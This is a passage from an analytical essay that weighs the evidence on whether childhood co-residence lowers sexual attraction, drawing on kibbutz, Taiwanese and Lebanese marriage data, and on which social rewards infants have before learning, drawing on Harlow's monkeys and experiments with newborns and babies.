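Fraley and Marks conclude that people are attracted to kin when they do not know they are related, and that the taboo suppresses the attraction once they know. Lieberman and colleagues replied in *The Relationship Between Familial Resemblance and Sexual Attraction* (2011) that existing evolutionary models could explain all three results. The blog post *Incest and Humor* summarises their explanations. A stranger may look more appealing in contrast to a parent glimpsed just before. One's own face is not a relative's, so the second experiment did not test aversion to kin. Students who have just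 heard that a study is about incest may not want to admit that they like the faces.

The reply is most persuasive about the second experiment. Westermarck's theory is about people one grew up with, and the 2007 model lists resemblance only as a possible extra cue, with a question mark. So a man could be averse to his sister and still be attracted to a stranger who looks like her. The contrast explanation for the first experiment is plausible, but it needs testing, for example by flashing a picture of an unattractive stranger. The third experiment does suggest that knowledge can change what people report, though it doesn't show whether their desire changed.

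Other experiments with faces give mixed results. In one of DeBruine's earlier studies, described in the same Association for Psychological Science article, people found opposite-sex faces less attractive for a short-term relationship when the faces resembled their own, the reverse of what Fraley and Marks found. In a village on the Indonesian island of Sumba, according to *Facial resemblance and attractiveness* (2011), women preferred male faces that did not resemble their own and men preferred female faces that did not resemble their mothers', at least for long-term relationships. But Watkins, DeBruine and colleagues (2011), in *Like father, like self*, found that women's closeness to their fathers predicted how much they liked male faces resembling their own. These results are compatible with Bateson's idea that early familiarity shapes tastes in strangers, but they provide little evidence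 about desire for the people one grew up with.

### From a private aversion to a rule for everyone

Westermarck also thought the aversion gave rise to the taboo. In his view, people disgusted by the thought of incest come to disapprove of it, and their disapproval becomes custom and then law. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, sets out two problems with this explanation.

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised the "representation problem" in 1983, which is that the aversion is to people one lived with as a child, whereas the taboo is on sex with siblings. If the aversion had produced the taboo, the rule ought to forbid sex with childhood housemates and allow it with a sister who grew up elsewhere. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf raised the "moralisation problem", which is that a person's aversion concerns their own behaviour, and it isn't obvious why it should make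 them care what other people do with their siblings, since people dislike many things without wanting to forbid them to others.

Neven Sesardic replies to Williams that people misread the cause of their own feelings. A man who notices no desire for his sister will think the reason is that she is his sister, because "sister" is a more natural category than "person I spent my early childhood with". Cofnas objects that the category may seem natural only because societies already have rules about siblings, and the theory has to explain those rules. Early humans may often have grown up close to children who were not their siblings, and less close to siblings many years older or younger.

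Cofnas accepts, though, that childbirth is hard to miss and that "children of the same mother" might have been an easy category to form. The maternal cue supports Sesardic's position, because if older children become averse to the babies they saw their mother nurse, their aversion is already close to the one the taboo expresses. Williams's objection is strongest against a mechanism that relies only on years spent in the same house.

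Westermarck's own account suggests an answer to the moralisation problem, and Cofnas calls this answer the vicarious disgust hypothesis. On this hypothesis, hearing about other people's incest arouses the disgust one would feel in their place, and that disgust makes the act seem wrong. The evidence that disgust can make a harmless act seem wrong is weak. In the best-known experiment, Wheatley and Haidt had people hypnotised to feel disgust on reading a certain word, then asked them to judge a student who chose discussion topics that would interest everyone. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of how wrong this was rose from 2.7 without the word in the description to 14 with it, which is still hardly wrong at all. Most people also find picking one's nose in private disgusting but not immoral.

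Lieberman and Lobel (2012) tested this more directly by surveying adults from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. The longer two people had lived in the same group, the more sexually averse they were to each other. In the first of two surveys, however, time spent with peers had no significant effect on whether people thought sex between group members was wrong. In the second, people ranked ten acts by how wrong they were, and those who had lived longer with opposite-sex peers ranked sex between group members as somewhat worse (a correlation of 0.34). But on average, people ranked it as less wrong than speeding on the highway, and far less wrong than sex between a brother and sister. Cofnas concludes that they did not really regard it as immoral.

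In the Californian survey, people who had lived longer with a sibling condemned sibling incest more strongly, which is better evidence that private feeling influences moral judgement. But all the students surveyed had grown up in a society that already had the taboo, and even those who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked sibling incest near the middle of the list. The survey therefore helps explain why some people hold the rule more strongly than others, but it cannot show how the rule began.

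Cofnas considers two other origins for the incest taboo. Shor and Simchai argue that people in small, close-knit groups they cannot easily leave suppress attraction to one another, or forbid it, because a failed romance could break up the group. This explanation has similar problems, since it gives me a reason to want restraint in my own family but no reason to care what the neighbours do. Cofnas favours the other possibility, that people noticed that incest produced sick children. Burton reported in 1973 that this was the most common reason given for the taboo across many cultures, and Durham later found fairly widespread awareness of the danger in a more systematic study. Neither origin makes the taboo inevitable. Cofnas notes that many traditional societies had no norm about sibling incest, and that commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred sibling marriage for at least two and a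 half centuries.

If people did notice the danger, that would answer Freud's question about why a taboo was needed. Everyone in a small band would have helped to support a child too ill to work. So even if most people never felt tempted by incest, they would have had a reason to forbid it to the few who wanted it, such as siblings who had grown up apart.

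## What marriage records from Israel, Taiwan and Lebanon show

Brothers and sisters usually share genes, a home and a taboo, so it is hard to tell from siblings alone which of these reduces sexual attraction. A few societies have separated these factors. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children ate, slept and showered together and were free to marry each other as adults. In Taiwan, parents made many sons marry a girl who had grown up in the same house. In Lebanon, families encouraged marriage between cousins who had been close since childhood. Researchers call such cases natural experiments, because history rather than an experimenter varied the factor under study. If early closeness lowers attraction, people should seldom choose to marry childhood companions, and those made to do so should have fewer children and more divorces.

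### Marriage in the kibbutzim

Kibbutzim are rural collective communities, and until the early 1980s most raised their children collectively. From birth, children of about the same age lived in a children's house with a trained caregiver and saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon. A typical group had about 15 members, and few left before age 18.

According to Pearson, the sociologist Yonina Talmon (1964) studied 125 couples in three kibbutzim and found none in which both partners had grown up in the same peer group from birth. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher then collected records of 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim. Shor and Simchai's *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009) reports that only 14 of these were between members of the same peer group, and that none of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years. The abstract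 of Shepher's 1971 article, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports no marriages within a peer group. This may be because he counted only couples who had been together without a break. He concluded that children who live together go through "negative imprinting", which puts them off each other as mates and is complete by the age of six.

Whether fourteen marriages is few depends on how many we should expect. Shepher's own estimate was about 4%, or 111 marriages. Suppose a woman has six male peers in her group, roughly the average number of opposite-sex peers among the people Shor and Simchai later interviewed. If she picks a husband at random from 150 men, the chance that he comes from her group is 4%. If she picks from 1,200 men, it is 0.5%, which is the rate Shepher found. Few people from the kibbutzim married very young, and almost all first served in the army, where they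 met many other possible partners. Women also tend to prefer men a few years older, and a group of children born in the same year contains none. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) cites a reanalysis by Hartung (1985), who took the other available partners into account and found that the marriage rate within peer groups was close to what chance would produce.

The 14 couples are more informative because they all married within their group, so army service and age gaps matter much less. Since membership was stable, most pairs in a group had probably been together from birth. If only half had, and people chose among their peers at random, the chance that none of the 14 couples had been together from birth is about 1 in 16,000. If only a fifth had, it is still about 4%. So people who married a peer seem to have preferred one who had arrived late or been away.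 This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Shepher chose the age of six after seeing his data. Late arrivals may also have been easier to marry because the community did not regard them as siblings.

Shepher maintained that nobody discouraged these marriages and that parents even liked them. His evidence for the parents' approval was one parent's joke about a boy who turned up in a girl's bed. But Talmon wrote that the groups discouraged couples as a threat to solidarity, and Rabin (1965) compared the prohibition on sexual contact between peers to the taboo between brother and sister. Such pressure could have kept people from marrying their peers without making them desire those peers any less.

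### Attraction among kibbutz peers

Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim to find out what they had felt toward the peers they had lived with from birth until at least the age of six. A third reported strong attraction to at least one of these peers, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Forty-three per cent had been indifferent, and only two people, both women, described aversion.

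Few of them had acted on their feelings, and only three had had full consensual intercourse with a member of their group. In explaining why they had not been attracted or had not pursued the attraction, half of the interviewees said they did not want to harm the group. Fifteen had feared rejection, and only ten said that their peers were like siblings. One man had wanted a one-night stand with several of the girls but did not want to live with the consequences. The relationships that did occur began when the group had broken up or was about to. One woman started seeing a former classmate only when he visited her in New York after their army service, and they kept it secret from their families. An observer living in the kibbutz could easily have missed such cases, which weakens Shepher's finding of no sexual activity between peers in the one kibbutz he studied closely.

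These interviews are strong evidence against the claim that a shared childhood reliably produces aversion, but weaker evidence against the claim that it lowers attraction, because Shor and Simchai did not measure how attracted the same people were to outsiders. Suppose a boy would have been attracted to three of six girls he met at sixteen, but was attracted to only one of the six he grew up with. Growing up together would have reduced his attraction by two thirds, yet he would still count as attracted to his peers. Some interviewees said they had felt less for peers than for others, while about ten said the attraction was as strong as any other.

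The interviewers may also have encouraged the answers they expected, and some people were recalling feelings from half a century earlier. Shor and Simchai reply that they kept their hypotheses to themselves, and that people from communities that disapproved of these feelings would be more likely to hide them than invent them.

Shor and Simchai think that attraction depended mainly on how united the group was. In their statistical model, the odds of attraction were about 80 to 110 times higher in loose groups than in close ones. This estimate is very imprecise because the model had six predictors and only 60 people. The same interviewee also supplied both the description of the group and the report of attraction. The result may not contradict Westermarck, since members often described close groups as like a family, and his hypothesis was about people "living very closely together". Maryanski,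 Sanderson and Russell made a similar point about close families. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai answer that Westermarck's theory is about early contact and does not include social cohesion, but they accept that habituation probably reduces attraction.

Attraction was also more common among interviewees from kibbutzim with open attitudes to sex, and less common among those who had grown up before the sexual revolution of the late 1960s. Social pressure may have suppressed attraction, or people with a stricter upbringing may be less willing to talk about it.

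Lieberman and Lobel asked 49 people how they would react to kissing or having sex with each of their former peers. On a scale from −10 for strong aversion to 10 for strong attraction, men averaged −2.05 in one sample and −1.39 in the other. These averages indicate mild aversion, but the scores varied so much that some men must have been neutral or attracted. More years together went with stronger aversion only among men. Shor points out that women found sex with a peer more appealing the longer they had lived with him, which Westermarck's hypothesis does not predict.

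Shor thinks the survey and interview results conflict less than they seem to. The survey averaged a person's feelings about all his peers, but the interviews counted a single attraction. The survey also asked adults, some probably married to other people, about their present feelings, while the interviews were mostly about adolescence.

Like the people in the survey, Shor and Simchai's interviewees were far more negative about sex between siblings than between peers, although they had spent much more of their childhood with their peers. Time spent together therefore cannot explain the difference by itself. The incest taboo might explain it, since it was as strong in the kibbutzim as elsewhere. Seeing one's mother care for a baby might also explain it, though Shor doubts that children living in separate houses saw this often.

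### Little daughters-in-law in Taiwan

In much of China, including Taiwan, a family could find a wife for its son in two ways. In a "major" marriage, the bride arrived as an adult, and the couple usually first met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, the family took in a small girl, often a baby, and brought her up to marry the son. The future mother-in-law often nursed her. A woman who had a son and then a daughter commonly gave the daughter away and raised her son's future wife instead. When the anthropologist Arthur Wolf began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half the women over thirty had married in the minor fashion.

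These couples had little choice about whom they married, so the evidence comes from what happened afterwards. From 1905, the Japanese colonial government required households to report every birth, adoption, marriage and divorce to the police. Wolf's *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* reports on more than 20,000 marriages reconstructed from these registers. Women who had joined their husband's family at an early age had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbours about the private lives of 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had affairs. Wolf's earlier study of the registers, *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction* (1970), also reported fewer children and more divorces in such marriages.

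Wolf then compared minor marriages with one another by the wife's age when she first met her husband. The second column of figures combines fertility with divorce by subtracting five births for every divorce, his rough estimate of how many births a divorce prevented.

| Wife's age at first meeting | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 2 | 210 | 159 |
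| 4 | 238 | 176 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 8 | 242 | 222 |
| 10 | 265 | 220 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

The first years seem to matter most. Fertility rose by about 15 births for each year that arrival was delayed between infancy and age three, when the rate was 229, and by about 5 for each year between three and ten. This later rise does not fit Shepher's idea that the process is over by six, and Wolf puts the end of the relevant period at about ten.

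The husband's age at first meeting mattered much less. When the wife had arrived as a baby, fertility was about the same whether the boy was one year old or seven. About 5% of the brides had arrived before their husband was born, often because a childless couple hoped that adopting a girl would bring them a son. Wolf could therefore also study couples in which the husband was younger. The fertility rate was 180 when the girl was a baby and the boy was under five at their first meeting, and 193 when the boy was the baby and the girl was under five. He concludes that the two sexes are equally sensitive to early contact, and that the younger partner's age when they meet is what matters.

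### Other reasons for unhappy marriages

Minor marriages may have failed for reasons unrelated to familiarity, such as their low standing. They lacked the feast and exchange of gifts that came with a major marriage, and neighbours sometimes ridiculed them. This could help explain why they did worse than major marriages, but it doesn't explain the differences in the table, because minor marriages had low standing whether the girl had arrived at two months or at ten years.

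Ill-treatment is harder to dismiss. Ethnographers, including Wolf, reported that families routinely beat these girls, and a girl who arrived earlier would have suffered for longer. If the treatment also damaged her health, it might have lowered her fertility directly. Mattison, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls*, therefore expected adopted girls to die more often. In registers covering 74,692 people, they found that adoption either protected girls or made no difference to their risk of dying.

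*Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan* (Mattison, Seabright and colleagues, 2018) looked separately at 1,012 girls whom families had probably adopted as brides for their sons. The registers did not record the purpose of an adoption, so the researchers inferred it from whether the family already had a suitable son. In early life, these girls' risk of death was about 23% lower than that of daughters who stayed with their parents. Their risk was higher than that of girls adopted for other reasons, so they may have received somewhat worse care than those girls.

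These results make severe neglect unlikely as a general explanation, although families may have chosen healthy babies. The reported affairs also count against poor health, because a woman too ill to want sex with her husband would probably not look for it elsewhere. But a girl can survive years of beatings and still hate the people responsible, and critics such as Leavitt suggest that these wives resented their husbands, whom the parents had favoured throughout childhood.

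Wolf's figures allow a partial test of this. If resentment or low standing were the whole explanation, the boy's age should make no difference among girls who arrived as babies, because they all had the same number of years in which to become resentful. But fertility was 238 when the boy was already eight, compared with 187 when he was seven. Wolf suggests that a schoolboy and a baby did not really grow up together. Fertility was lower with older boys (201 at nine, 207 at ten, and less after that), but there were few such marriages, so the figures support his view only weakly.

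Dwight Read proposes instead that the couple grew up believing they were brother and sister, and learned otherwise only when it was time to consummate the marriage. They would then have felt that they were breaking the incest taboo. This could explain most of the pattern, since a girl who arrived at eight would know that she had come from another family. But it depends on the children not knowing that they weren't siblings, which is hard to believe of a household that followed the custom as Pearson describes it, in which people called the girl a "little bride".

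Fertility is also an indirect measure of desire. Shor and Simchai point out that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, and take this as a sign that some sexual interest remained. But births show only that the couple had sex, and a wife in traditional China had little power to refuse. Because wives had so little power, Wolf argues, the husbands must have been reluctant too, or their wives' feelings could hardly have lowered the birth rate so much.

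### Cousins in Lebanon

The anthropologist Justine McCabe did fieldwork in the 1970s in a Lebanese village where men often married their father's brother's daughter. These cousins often grew up together, and they joked and were as informal with each other as siblings. Shor and Simchai report that McCabe (1983) found their marriages produced 23% fewer children than other marriages and ended in divorce four times as often.

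Cousins share genes, so inbreeding might explain some of the difference in the number of children. But according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, McCabe also found fewer children and more divorces in these marriages than in marriages between other kinds of first cousin. Those cousins are just as closely related, so the comparison largely avoids this problem. Inbreeding also would not directly explain the divorces. However, families may have pushed harder for marriages on the father's side, and that pressure may have made couples unhappier. McCabe called the study preliminary, and she considered her few informal interviews about affairs too incomplete to report.

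### Lower attraction and its possible causes

These cases have largely different weaknesses. Community disapproval might explain why few kibbutz peers married, but Taiwanese and Lebanese families wanted their couples to marry and have children. Low standing and beatings might explain the Taiwanese results but have no obvious counterpart in the kibbutzim. It is therefore reasonable to think that growing up together tends to lower sexual attraction. Taiwan provides most of the evidence, because the registers cover many marriages and the outcome varies with age. The effect is far from complete, and these studies give little reason to call it disgust.

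The marriage records are weaker evidence of how the effect arises. Habituation, a detector for kin, and attachment through care could all make childhood companions less attractive. If only the number of years a couple spent together mattered, fertility should rise by about the same amount with each year that the girl arrived later. The steeper rise in the first three years suggests that early contact has a special effect. The kin detector proposed by Lieberman and colleagues could explain part of this, because a boy who saw his mother nursing the baby would treat her as a sister. But a boy of eight would have seen this too, so on that account fertility should not have risen in marriages where the husband was eight when the girl arrived.

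Wolf favours attachment, and thinks the younger child becomes attached to the older one, which would explain why the younger partner's age matters. He also considers two simpler explanations. One is that children increasingly play with their own sex from about the age of three, so a girl who arrived late would have had less to do with the boy. The other, from the anthropologist Hill Gates, is that children nursed by the same woman may come to smell alike and avoid each other for that reason. This explains why infancy matters so much, but not why arriving at four rather than nine still made a difference. The registers could help to test Gates's idea because they record when babies died or left for another family. A researcher could work out which women were probably still producing milk when they adopted a girl, and whether those girls went on to have fewer children.

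## Which social rewards infants have before learning

Wolf and Wilson both trace the aversion between childhood companions to attachment, which has to start from something a baby already likes. For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought this was milk. They thought a baby came to like its mother's face, voice and touch because these regularly accompanied milk when it was hungry. Learning theorists such as John Dollard and Neal Miller, who applied Hull's ideas to personality, held this view, and many psychoanalysts reached a similar one by treating the breast as the origin of a child's love.

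If they were right, all social rewards are learned. But if babies enjoy some kinds of company from the start, a theory of status needs fewer steps than Hull's chain of pairings.

One reason to doubt the feeding theory, which Harlow (1958) pointed out in *The Nature of Love*, is that people go on loving their mothers long after weaning, while drives derived from hunger and thirst fade fairly quickly in the laboratory once they are no longer rewarded (extinction). This is only suggestive, and weaker than Harlow's evidence from monkeys, because mothers usually go on giving comfort and help.

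### Cloth and wire mothers

Harlow's laboratory separated more than 60 baby macaques from their mothers within hours of birth and bottle-fed them. The babies clung to the gauze pads that covered their cage floors, and threw tantrums when someone took the pads away to change them. This suggested that soft contact mattered to them in its own right.

To compare contact with food, Harlow built two kinds of artificial mother. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were warm, and either could supply milk. Eight newborn monkeys each lived in a cage with access to one mother of each kind. Only the cloth mother gave milk in four of the cages, and only the wire mother did in the other four. Equipment recorded how long each monkey spent on each mother over 165 days.

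Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. In a film transcript published by Macmillan, the narrator says that one monkey that fed from the wire mother spent 17 to 18 hours a day on the cloth one. The monkeys fed by the wire mother also responded to her less as they got older. If the feeding theory were right, they should have grown fonder of her as she fed them.

*Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes two further tests that gave the same result. In one, the experimenters frightened the babies with a mechanical bear that marched forward beating a drum. The babies overwhelmingly went to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. In the other, four of the monkeys could open a door to look at something outside. They opened it about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another baby monkey, but no more often to see the wire mother than to see an empty box.

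This last result is odd because the wire mother had signalled milk to some of these monkeys, much as Wolfe's poker chips signalled grapes, so it should have acquired some value for them. Perhaps it did, but only when they were hungry. Eight monkeys would normally be too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference in hours was very large and was in the same direction in both groups.

The experiment therefore refutes the claim that feeding is what attaches a baby monkey to its mother. The attachment could still be learned, because soft contact may be the innate reward from which the monkey learns to value everything else about her. Some of Harlow's observations fit this idea well. In an unfamiliar room, the monkeys showed about half as much distress if the cloth mother was there. If she was not, they clutched a cloth diaper, but it never calmed them, so by then they wanted her in particular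 and not just softness. In later tests, they were also much calmer when she sat inside a clear plastic box, where they could see but not touch her, which suggests that the sight of her had become valuable to them.

One monkey had learned to prefer a mother without a face. It was born a month early, before Harlow had designed a proper head, so its cloth mother had a plain wooden ball for a head. After 180 days, he gave it two mothers with painted faces. The monkey turned the heads around to see the blank side, and later pulled them off.

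The exact innate reward is less clear. Harlow thought that clinging mattered as well as softness, because the monkeys responded differently to a cloth mother and a cloth-covered slope. For the first two weeks, the eight babies had a heating pad wrapped in gauze on the cage floor, so some of the cloth's appeal may have come from warmth or familiarity. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Harlow saw a one-day-old monkey respond to the pads.

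Harlow also kept four monkeys without any artificial mother until they were about eight months old. When he then gave them both a cloth mother and a wire one, they screamed and kept as far away as they could. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. The original eight had spent about twice as long on the cloth mother, but these four were also older, so he could not be sure that their early life explained the difference. In 1958 he had no doubt that they had come to love her. A year later he wrote that isolation had left them unable to form a lasting bond. Studies of children from institutions can examine this possibility in people.

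### Gentle touch in people

Human babies do not have to cling to their mothers as monkeys do, so the reward could differ between the species. But human skin contains nerve fibres, called C-tactile fibres, that respond best to light stroking at about the speed of a caress, and adults tend to find that speed the most pleasant. As with sugar, genes can specify the receptor, and it responds no matter who does the stroking.

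Having a receptor for touch does not mean that touch feels good before any learning. Parents stroke babies while feeding and warming them, so adults who enjoy being stroked could have learned to. Stijovic and colleagues found that experiments on social reward in humans rely heavily on visual rewards such as pictures of faces, while those on animals use real contact such as play, grooming and huddling. Touch, the social reward with the best evidence in monkeys, has therefore been studied less in people than it should be.

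### A voice heard before birth

Newborns can already suck, so in 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer tested whether ten babies less than three days old would change how they sucked to hear their mothers. The Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother's voice* explains that each baby sucked on a nipple connected to recording equipment, and the length of the pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether the baby heard its own mother or another woman reading a children's story. The babies adjusted their pauses to hear their mothers.

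None of the newborns had spent more than 12 hours with their mothers since birth, according to *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen* (Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl, 2015). They could have learned something in that time, but later experiments suggest that most of the learning happens in the womb. Newborns like a recording of their mother's voice even more when researchers filter it to sound as it would have in the womb. They don't prefer their father's voice to another man's, though they can tell the two apart. They also don't prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's when both women whisper.

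In 1986, DeCasper and Melanie Spence asked women to read the same passage aloud every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. According to The Artful Parent, the newborns preferred that passage to an unfamiliar one, even when a stranger read it. It is implausible that genes specify a liking for *The Cat in the Hat*, so the newborns must have come to value it through experience.

Feeding cannot easily explain this. A fetus gets its food continuously through the umbilical cord, so its mother's voice does not signal a meal, and it does not seem to signal any other reward. A simpler explanation is that the brain treats familiar sounds as good, much as a chick comes to prefer a red box after a few minutes near it. In that case, a preference for the familiar is innate, and the fetus learns to value its mother's voice without the sort of reward that Hull's theory requires.

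Recognising a voice is also different from wanting to hear it. Moon and colleagues gave 36 newborns a chance to hear either their mother or a stranger say the single word "baby". Earlier brain recordings had shown that newborns can distinguish voices from a sample this short. But these babies sucked 28.7 times a minute for their mother and 27.0 times for the stranger, a difference that could easily be chance. A group of 24 babies who heard only strangers did not suck significantly less overall. The researchers excluded another 29 babies, mostly because they were drowsy. Such exclusions are usual in this sort of work and make a weak preference hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to infer reward from brain activity alone.

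### Does attention reinforce a baby's sounds?

By three months, babies smile and coo at people, and several experimenters have tried to increase this by giving them attention. *An Evaluation of the Effects of Adult Social Interaction on Infant Vocalizations* (Hafen, 2011) reviews the attempts with sounds. In the earliest, Harriet Rheingold, Jacob Gewirtz and Helen Ross (1959) smiled at 21 babies, spoke to them and touched them whenever they made a sound. The babies made more sounds than when nobody responded. Brackbill (1958) had already used reinforcement with smiling in *Extinction of the Smiling Response in Infants*, and studied how the schedule of reinforcement affected the decline in smiling after reinforcement stopped.

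Kathleen Bloom and others objected that attention might trigger cooing without rewarding it. Tickling makes a child laugh, but that doesn't mean the child laughs in order to be tickled. Similarly, a smiling adult might make a baby coo whether or not the baby had just cooed. Rheingold and her colleagues could not rule this out, because the babies in their comparison condition got no attention. That condition may also have upset the babies, which would probably have made them coo less. In both Brackbill's experiment and Rheingold's, babies reportedly began to fuss and cry when an adult looked at them without responding.

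To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to give the same amount of attention while changing its timing.

| When the adult responds | Cooing if attention reinforces it | Cooing if attention only sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Low | Low |
| Straight after each sound | High | High |
| Equally often, but regardless of the baby's sounds | Lower | High |
| Equally often, but only after a period of silence | Lowest | High |

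Bloom and Esposito (1975) used the third condition. Some babies got a response straight after each sound, while others got the same amount of attention on a schedule unrelated to their sounds. Both groups made more sounds than they had with an unresponsive adult, and the groups did not differ significantly. Masataka (1993) found the same with babies of three and four months. These results support Bloom's objection.

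Weisberg (1963) had instead found that babies made the most sounds when an adult said "yeah", smiled and stroked their chin straight after each sound. Babies in other groups made fewer sounds when the adult did this on a fixed timetable, or when a door chime followed each sound. This suggests that both the timing and the social nature of the response matter, though the study had only 33 babies, split into six groups of five or six.

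The third condition has its own weakness, because some of the badly timed attention will follow a sound by chance. If a baby coos at random, once every five seconds on average, about 18% of the adult's smiles will come within a second after a coo, whatever the adult's timetable. Occasional reward can keep a behaviour going, as the surgeon's example showed, so these smiles might be enough to maintain the cooing.

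The fourth condition avoids this, since attention comes only when the baby has been quiet. Claire Poulson used it in 1983 and found that babies made consistently more sounds when attention followed their sounds than when it followed silence, although they got similar amounts of attention in both conditions. She found the same in babies with Down syndrome in 1988. If attention only prompted babies to make sounds, its timing should have made little difference. Pelaez, Virues-Ortega and Gewirtz (2011) got a similar result when mothers imitated their babies' sounds, but each baby took part in only one 11-minute session.

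In Hafen's own experiment, babies did not consistently vocalize more when an adult responded to their sounds. She suggests that some babies may make sounds because they enjoy hearing themselves, in which case an adult's reaction would add little. Attention probably reinforces babies' sounds, at least for some babies and in some conditions. It probably also prompts sounds, and we can't tell from Rheingold's experiment how much of the increase came from each effect.

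Even clear evidence that attention reinforces behavior at three months would not show that it is an innate reward, because babies could have learned to value it through feeding. By that age a baby has had hundreds of feeds, far more than it took for a smile to gain value in the earlier example. One possible test is to compare mothers with strangers. If attention had become rewarding only because it went with food, a mother's attention should be more reinforcing than that of a stranger who has never fed the baby. Wiegerink and colleagues (1974) found no such difference, but they tested only six babies, and a liking for the mother's attention could already have spread to other people.

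The experiments also combined several signals. Rheingold's babies received a smile, a voice and a touch together, so if touch is innately rewarding, it could have caused most of the effect. Todd and Palmer (1968) separated the signals to some extent by playing a recorded voice for five seconds after each sound a baby made. The babies made more sounds than they did without the recording, and the increase was larger if they could see an adult. But the comparison condition again had no response, so Bloom's objection still applies.

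### Babbling and a responsive toy car

Attention can also change the kind of sounds that babies make. Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, studied eight-month-old babies playing with their mothers. After ten minutes of ordinary play, half the mothers responded to their babies' sounds by smiling, moving closer and touching them, without speaking. Each of the other mothers did the same things equally often, but in time with a different baby's sounds. This lasted ten minutes, according to Sohn's *The Social Side of Baby Talk*.

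Babies whose mothers responded to them made more sounds than the other babies, and more of these were well-formed syllables such as "da". They kept this advantage for at least ten minutes after the treatment ended. Bloom's objection hardly applies here, since the other babies got the same amount of attention. The babies can't have been copying their mothers either, because the mothers were silent. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers did speak, and babies of nine and a half months took up features of their mothers' speech only if it came in response to their own babbling.

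These experiments show that a mother's reaction can teach a baby to speak more clearly, but they are poor evidence that the reaction is innately rewarding. By eight months, a baby has had plenty of time to learn to associate a mother's smile with other rewards. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* describes research suggesting that babies of three to five months are already learning that their sounds affect adults. Those with more responsive caregivers more strongly expected strangers to respond too.

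Perhaps babies like getting a response, whether it comes from a person or an object. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes an experiment in which some babies played with a toy car that rolled forward and made a vowel sound whenever they babbled. Others had an unfamiliar person who made a similar sound, smiled and touched their shoulder. Comparison groups had a car or a person that responded at random. After ten minutes, the car or person stopped responding for two minutes. All the groups became noisier, but the babies with the responsive car babbled most, and they grabbed the car and pushed it about.

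Animals often try harder for a short time when a reward stops, so the outburst suggests that the babies had valued the car's responses. If they found those responses rewarding even though a car can't give affection, part of what babies enjoy in a person's attention may be their own effect on that person. Enjoying that effect is close to the general drive for influence from which Cannell derives the ambition for status. But the size of the outburst isn't a good measure of which partner the babies liked more, because babies are used to people turning away, for example to answer the phone, so a person who stops responding may surprise them less than a car that does.

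### Do infants prefer helpers?

Some psychologists claim that babies respond to much more than touch and attention. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies of six and ten months prefer individuals who help others. This would matter for theories of status, because a baby who can judge how one stranger treats another already has part of what it needs to understand reputation.

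*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the original experiment, in which babies watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for one of the two characters, most chose the helper. Critics replied that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, and that babies might simply like whichever character was associated with the bouncing. Hamlin tested the two explanations against each other in new experiments and concluded that the preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

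Other researchers had trouble getting the basic result.

- Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, made two attempts to repeat a related experiment, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another to open a box. Neither attempt found a reliable preference.
- Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, let 20 babies choose repeatedly. Their first choices resembled the earlier results, but they did not choose consistently after that.
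- Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the experiment, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

None of these is decisive alone. If 16 of 32 infants choose the helper, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, carried out a much larger test. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories and could use the results of 567, who were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49% chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed an object instead of a climber, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

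Babies may still prefer helpers in some other situation or at a later age. The original finding had been influential for years before this test, but small experiments can mislead. If babies choose at random, 12 or more in a group of 16 will reach for the helper about 4% of the time. When many laboratories run such experiments and journals mostly publish the striking results, some published preferences will be due to chance.

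The same caution applies to the other findings about infants, but to different degrees. DeCasper and Fifer tested only ten newborns, but other experiments have since found a preference for the mother's voice with different kinds of speech. The toy car finding needs an independent test before anyone bases much of a theory on it.

### Innate, learned or undecided

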